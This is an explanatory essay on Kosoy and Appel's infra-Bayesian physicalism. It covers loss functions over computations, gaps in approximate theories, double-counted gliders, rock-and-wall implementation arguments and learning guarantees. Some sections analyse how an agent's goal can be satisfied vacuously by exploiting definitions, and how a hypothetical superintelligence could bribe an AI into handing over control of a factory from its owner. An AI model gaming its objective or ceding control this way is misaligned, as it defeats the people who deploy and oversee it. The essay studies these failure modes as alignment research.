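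Kosoy designed a variant in case people turn out to be Cartesian agents, and it explicitly brings back bridge rules. The AI treats itself as an ordinary part of the universe but treats its user as special. Each hypothesis must include a map from physical states to the user's actions and observations, and a longer map makes the hypothesis less probable. The AI may then believe that it is in a simulation when an ordinary physicalist agent would not. Kosoy doesn't consider this a failure of alignment, since the user would find the same hypothesis compelling. This is only partly reassuring, because a powerful AI might act on such arguments even though few people do.

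### When the real world only roughly fits

AIXI-atomic, which could believe only in classical atoms, ended up believing in an enormous atomic computer that simulated quantum physics. An agent that values computations avoids this because its goal and its beliefs don't have to use the same physics. Its engineers can define diamond in terms of classical atoms, while the agent believes in quantum fields and checks whether those fields run a simulation of those atoms.

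However, the simulation will never be exactly right. $T$ may model a wire as a uniform rod, although real steel has grains and impurities. This needn't matter for a single calculation, because the transform checks whether the wire depends on $T$'s output, not whether the two agree. If the wire always springs back one degree further than $T$ calculates, $T$'s result can still be inferred from how far the wire springs back.

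The loss function is stricter. A history counts only if each state in it is exactly what $T$ returns for the state before. If the real wire departs from $T$ once in a thousand steps on average, the chance that it follows $T$ for 10,000 steps is

$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.00005$$

After a departure, the universe may keep running $T$ from the state the wire actually reached. But those calculations belong to a different history, and the loss function scores any missing part of a history as if the worst possible events had happened there. So a factory that made good paperclips for years could score little better than one that closed after a day.

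The engineers can allow for gaps in the theory by treating them as Knightian uncertainty. $T$ then takes an extra input $b$, which stands for whatever nature does that the theory doesn't determine. If $b$ can shift the angle by up to a degree either way, a real wire can depart from the simple calculation and still follow $T$. The engineers have to choose how large a gap to allow. If it is too small, real wires fall outside the theory. If it is so large that $b$ can be any angle, $T$ only copies $b$.

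Even a sensible gap can go wrong if the agent knows too much about $T$. This is an inference from the definition, and Kosoy and Appel do not consider the case. Let $T$ calculate a basic angle and add $b$, and let a wire count as a paperclip if it springs back less than 1.5 degrees. In a sealed warehouse, the basic angle is 2 degrees and the actual value of $b$ is 0.1, so the wire springs back 2.1 degrees and is defective. But an agent that knows the basic angle also knows that $T$ returns 1.2 degrees when $b$ is $-0.8$. That output is the same in every computational universe that remains possible, so the history with a good paperclip is also admissible, and the loss function selects the best admissible history. A camera would exclude that history, because the definition requires the states to match the agent's observations, but the agent has no observations from inside a sealed warehouse.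 The engineers could avoid this by making $b$ affect the result in such a complicated way that the agent has to run $T$ again for each value.

An example suggests why Kosoy and Appel left theories that involve chance as an open problem. Machine A makes a good paperclip 90 per cent of the time and machine B 10 per cent of the time. If $T$ outputs only these percentages, no calculation can determine whether a particular wire is good. Treating the outcome as nature's choice doesn't help, because both machines can then produce any sequence of good and bad wires, so the goal no longer distinguishes between them. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* shows how the agent's beliefs about the universe can include quantum probabilities. It doesn't cover probabilities in the theory that defines what the agent values, and engineers would need those to define diamond by its quantum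 mechanics.

### One glider counted twice

The loss function for gliders seemed to let one computed glider count as a thousand. Kosoy and Appel don't discuss this, so it is an inference from their formula, but one can check it against their two conditions on a region $C$ of the grid with cell states $h$. The region must contain everything that could have influenced its cells, and the rules of Life must produce those states in every computational universe in $\alpha$.

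Suppose a laptop has computed the 285 cell states that lead to one glider at step 4. The region is 11 cells wide at its base. Place a copy of it 20 cells to the right, so that the two don't overlap, and give each cell in the copy the state of the original:

$$C' = C \cup (C + 20), \qquad h'(t, c+20) = h(t, c)$$

Here $C+20$ is the region $C$ moved 20 columns. The first condition holds because everything that could have influenced a cell in the copy is also in the copy. The second holds because the program $T_t$ receives the states around a cell but not the cell's position, so it gets the same input for a cell in the copy as for the matching cell in the original. All members of $\alpha$ already agree on the output for that input, so they agree on the copied cell too, and the laptop doesn't have to compute anything more. Every complete history of the grid that matches $h'$ on $C'$ contains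 at least two gliders.

The same steps work for any number of copies. If a grid with $n$ gliders at step 4 has a loss of $1/(1+n)$, then $k$ copies guarantee a loss of at most $1/(1+k)$, which approaches 0 as $k$ grows. A universe that has computed one glider therefore scores as well as one that has computed a billion. The laws of physics are also the same everywhere, so a diamond maximiser built in the same way could simulate one small diamond and stop.

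A program that takes the whole starting grid as its input would fix this only if the agent doesn't know too much about it. The next state of a cell in Life depends on nine cells, so a table with $2^9 = 512$ rows contains all the rules. Suppose the universe computes that table, and the agent is certain that the whole-grid program only applies the table repeatedly. Then any two computational universes that agree on the 512 rows also agree about every grid at every later step, so every possible history of Life becomes admissible, including the one with the most gliders.

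The transform gives the same result whether or not an agent leaves out the programs it can work out from others. This is a problem for the engineers because all computer programs reduce to a few logical operations, so an agent that knew every such reduction would conclude that the universe runs every program. The theory can therefore distinguish universes only for an agent that hasn't worked out all the consequences of what it knows. No real agent has, but this means that the number of gliders an agent counts can depend on how much mathematics it has done.

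### What Mu can still offer

Mu, the superintelligence in a hypothetical universe, can still try to influence Kappa through a simulation, but the odds are no longer overwhelmingly in its favour. Kosoy and Appel think an agent could then defend itself with an algorithm "of 'consensus' type", which takes an action only if it is acceptable under all reasonably likely hypotheses.

Such a rule failed earlier because the true hypothesis could be 500 bits longer than the false one. If only the laws of physics count, the difference could be much smaller. Suppose Mu's laws are 30 bits shorter than ours. The true hypothesis then has about a billionth of the weight of the false one, and a rule of consulting every hypothesis with more than a ten-billionth of the leading weight would include it. It would also include many strange hypotheses, but far fewer than a rule with a threshold of $2^{-500}$.

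Another advantage of the theory may partly offset this. A physicalist agent gives more influence to hypotheses on which it is likely to exist. If Kappa's code has a one-in-a-million chance of ever being run under ordinary physics but is almost certain to be run in Mu's universe, Mu's hypothesis gains about 20 bits. The agent favors hypotheses that include evolution because evolution explains why observers exist, and it favors a universe full of beings who simulate observers for the same reason. Kosoy and Appel don't work out how large this effect would be. The mathematician who studied the theory with Kosoy noted that few people have looked for attacks designed for this kind of agent.

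An agent that values computations treats a simulated factory as a real one. Kosoy agreed with Filan that the loss function doesn't depend on which universe runs inside which. As long as Mu copies our world faithfully, running the wire machine is equally good whether or not Kappa lives in a simulation, so Kappa can be almost certain that it does without acting differently. Mu also can't use the trick that worked on a value bridge rule, of writing a list of a billion paperclips into electron spins. The spins have to depend on what $T$ outputs, so Mu has to run the calculations.

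Mu can therefore offer to simulate a million paperclips if Kappa hands over control. This is closer to a real offer than a trick, because Kappa gets what it wants if Mu's universe exists and Mu keeps its word. Kappa can only be wrong about whether that universe exists. Suppose Kappa makes 100 paperclips under either hypothesis if it keeps control, and none in our universe if it gives control away. Accepting is better if Mu's hypothesis has a probability above 1 in 10,000. If the odds are $2^{40}$ to 1 against Mu's hypothesis, Mu has to promise about 110 trillion paperclips. Mu can promise any number if Kappa believes it, so Kappa also needs a limit on how much any number of paperclips can be worth. Kosoy has said that loss functions over computations should be bounded for the same reason as ordinary ones.

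This does not help the owner of the factory, who loses control of it whether or not Mu pays. The agent is also more indifferent to where and when a computation happens than most people would expect. The same mathematician pointed out that the agent may be content to simulate the moments of a person's life a thousand years apart, and perhaps even out of order.

### Rocks, walls and calculators

Goals about computations would be empty if every object ran every program. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that something close to this is true of ordinary objects. Suppose a simple machine alternates between two states, A and B, for seven minutes. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can list its states minute by minute as $r_1$ to $r_7$. If we define "A" as being in $r_1$, $r_3$, $r_5$ or $r_7$, and "B" as being in $r_2$, $r_4$ or $r_6$, the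 rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine does. The same method works for any sequence of states.

John Searle made a similar point in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). His example was a wall that runs the word processor WordStar because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. Searle concluded that observers assign computation to physical systems, and that it is not a feature of physics itself. If so, any universe that contains a wall runs the engineers' simulation of paperclips, so nothing the agent does can improve its score.

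David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a sequence of matching states isn't enough for an object to run a program. A machine that runs a program would also have behaved correctly if it had been in a different state or received a different input, and Putnam's definition doesn't cover what the rock would have done then. Chalmers found that this requirement was still too weak, because a rock containing a reliable clock and a dial can meet it for any machine that takes no input. He therefore also required the program's states to have parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the object. The object's parts must influence one another in the way the program specifies, as they do in a computer running WordStar but not in a rock.

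The bridge transform resembles Chalmers's reply because it also depends on what would have been different. If a hypothesis gives a rock's molecules the same probabilities whether a program outputs 0 or 1, the distance between the two distributions is 0, and the rock gives no reason to think that the program runs. The later, conservative transform implies that the rock doesn't run the program.

But Chalmers changes the physical state and asks what the object would do next, while Kosoy and Appel change the program's output, which is a mathematical fact, and rely on the hypothesis to specify what would follow. Kosoy and Appel also don't require any internal structure, so 63 tiles in a 7 by 9 grid count as running "7 times 9". A printed table of answers would count too if its contents depend on the right programs, though Chalmers would not classify either the tiles or the table as a computer.

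The transform therefore doesn't rule out Searle's wall by itself. Under a contrived hypothesis, the molecules would have moved differently if WordStar had printed a different letter, and the transform would then classify the wall as running WordStar. The length of this hypothesis counts against it, since it has to specify the program, the pattern of molecules and the connection between them. If the hypothesis takes 300 more bits than ordinary physics and predicts nothing better, it has $2^{-300}$ times the weight of ordinary physics.

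A calculator is different because connecting it to arithmetic can improve the agent's predictions. Suppose the agent asks it 20 yes-or-no questions, then works out the answers and finds that the calculator was right every time. A hypothesis that connects the display to arithmetic predicted this, while one that treats the display as a series of coin tosses gave it a probability of about one in a million. However, a third hypothesis might predict the display just as well as the first from the calculator's circuits, without referring to arithmetic as a separate program, and it may be shorter. The preference for simplicity that stops the agent from finding programs in Searle's wall may therefore also lead it to overlook programs that the engineers wanted it to find, including $T$.

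### Whether two agents would agree

Kosoy and Appel ask whether there is an objective fact about which computations a universe runs. At first they suspect there isn't, because an agent that is certain of a program's output has to conclude that the universe runs the program.

Kosoy and Appel then suggest a possible solution, which relies on the agent being part of the universe. When the agent learns that 7 times 9 is 63, its memory changes, so the physical state of the universe now contains the answer. A second agent who knows that the first is rational has to accept this. The two may therefore agree on what is realised once each takes the other's knowledge into account. Kosoy and Appel would like to prove theorems of this kind, partly because an AI and its user need to agree on what is realised to minimise the same loss.

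The suggestion works well for answers that an agent has looked up or calculated. It works less well for the gliders, because a better mathematician would count more of them on the same laptop. The second agent can agree that the first agent's knowledge is now part of the universe, but that would mean the first agent made gliders by thinking about the rules of Life, which an engineer who wanted gliders on a screen would be unlikely to accept.

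Kosoy now calls the theory Formal Computational Realism and regards it as in one sense a rejection of physicalism, because it implies that a physical theory has no meaning without beliefs about computable mathematics. This puts the theory further from ordinary science than its original name suggested. One sceptic objected that taking it seriously would require believing that the universe contains an assignment of outputs to programs in addition to its physical state.

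The reader who questioned the need for physical states also asked how they would help identify paperclips in an unfamiliar theory. Kosoy replied that physical states don't solve that problem. The solution is to assert that facts about computations are the correct ontology, and then translate other ontologies into that one. De Blanc and Soares wanted to carry a goal from one theory of the world to another. Kosoy and Appel instead choose one ontology for values that no discovery in physics can replace, so a person who thinks paperclips have to be made of matter has no reason to accept the solution.

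The mathematics gave consistent answers to philosophical questions, but the sceptic also couldn't see how to get to those answers from everyday confusions about computation, and so considered the theory a plausible guess and not yet a solution. Kosoy judges such theories differently, by whether they are elegant, meet reasonable requirements and fit with other theories that people trust. The mathematician who spent three months on the theory also reported that even the simplest toy examples were very hard to calculate.

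### Learning guarantees

Kosoy and Appel expected physicalist agents to learn faster than Cartesian ones, but neither their original article nor *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proved this. Nobody has proved the usual guarantee, a limit on regret, for a physicalist agent. Regret is how much worse an agent does than it would have if it had known the true hypothesis from the start.

Kosoy has proposed a definition of what such an agent should learn. Learning about the physical universe is impossible in general, since some mistakes are irreversible and an agent can't try everything once. Learning about programs is safer, because the agent can run a program and see what it outputs. The proposal therefore has the agent train on a simulator before it acts in the world. But if the agent values computations, running a test program can affect its utility, because the program might contain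 paperclips or a person in pain. Kosoy's definition ignores these side effects during training, because an agent that took them into account usually couldn't run unlimited experiments.

Kosoy thinks that even after the 2025 revision, the theory lets an agent learn that a program is running but not learn with confidence that one isn't. For example, the agent may begin with a hypothesis that implies there is no simulated suffering, but evidence can't make it confident that there is none.

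The latest result from this line of research concerns a simpler problem. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a learner that repeatedly chooses among options, as a gambler chooses among slot machines. In the usual version of the problem, each option has fixed odds. Here the true hypothesis gives only a set of possible odds for each option, and an adversary picks from the set in every round. The regret after $T$ rounds is

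$$R_T = T\,V^{*} - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

where $T$ is now the number of rounds and $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$. $V^{*}$ is the best average reward that a player who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee against the adversary. This suits agents with Knightian uncertainty, because it doesn't require the learner's hypotheses to describe the world completely.

Kosoy and Pathak prove that when the rewards and the constraints on the odds are linear, a learner can keep its regret over $T$ rounds to roughly a multiple of $\sqrt{T}$ with a feasible amount of computing. $\sqrt{T}$ is 1 per cent of the number of rounds when $T$ is 10,000, and 0.1 per cent when $T$ is a million. No learner can do much better than this bound. Several slight generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for them.

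This is progress on one ingredient of the physicalist theory. But the learner in the proof is Cartesian. It chooses an option, sees an outcome and receives a reward, without having to work out which programs the universe runs or find itself among them. A guarantee for a physicalist agent would have to cover both tasks, as well as the conditions under which the agent can trust its memory and its computer.

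Such a guarantee doesn't seem close. Kosoy's *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for a small research group, lists the group's main areas of work as learning from reusable parts, agents that reason about their own thinking, and situations with several agents. Learning theory for physicalist agents isn't on the list, although the proposal mentions a method for aligning AI that depends on the physicalist theory. One likely reason is that there are still more open problems ready to work on than researchers to work on them, according to a later note to Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, an overview of the wider research programme.
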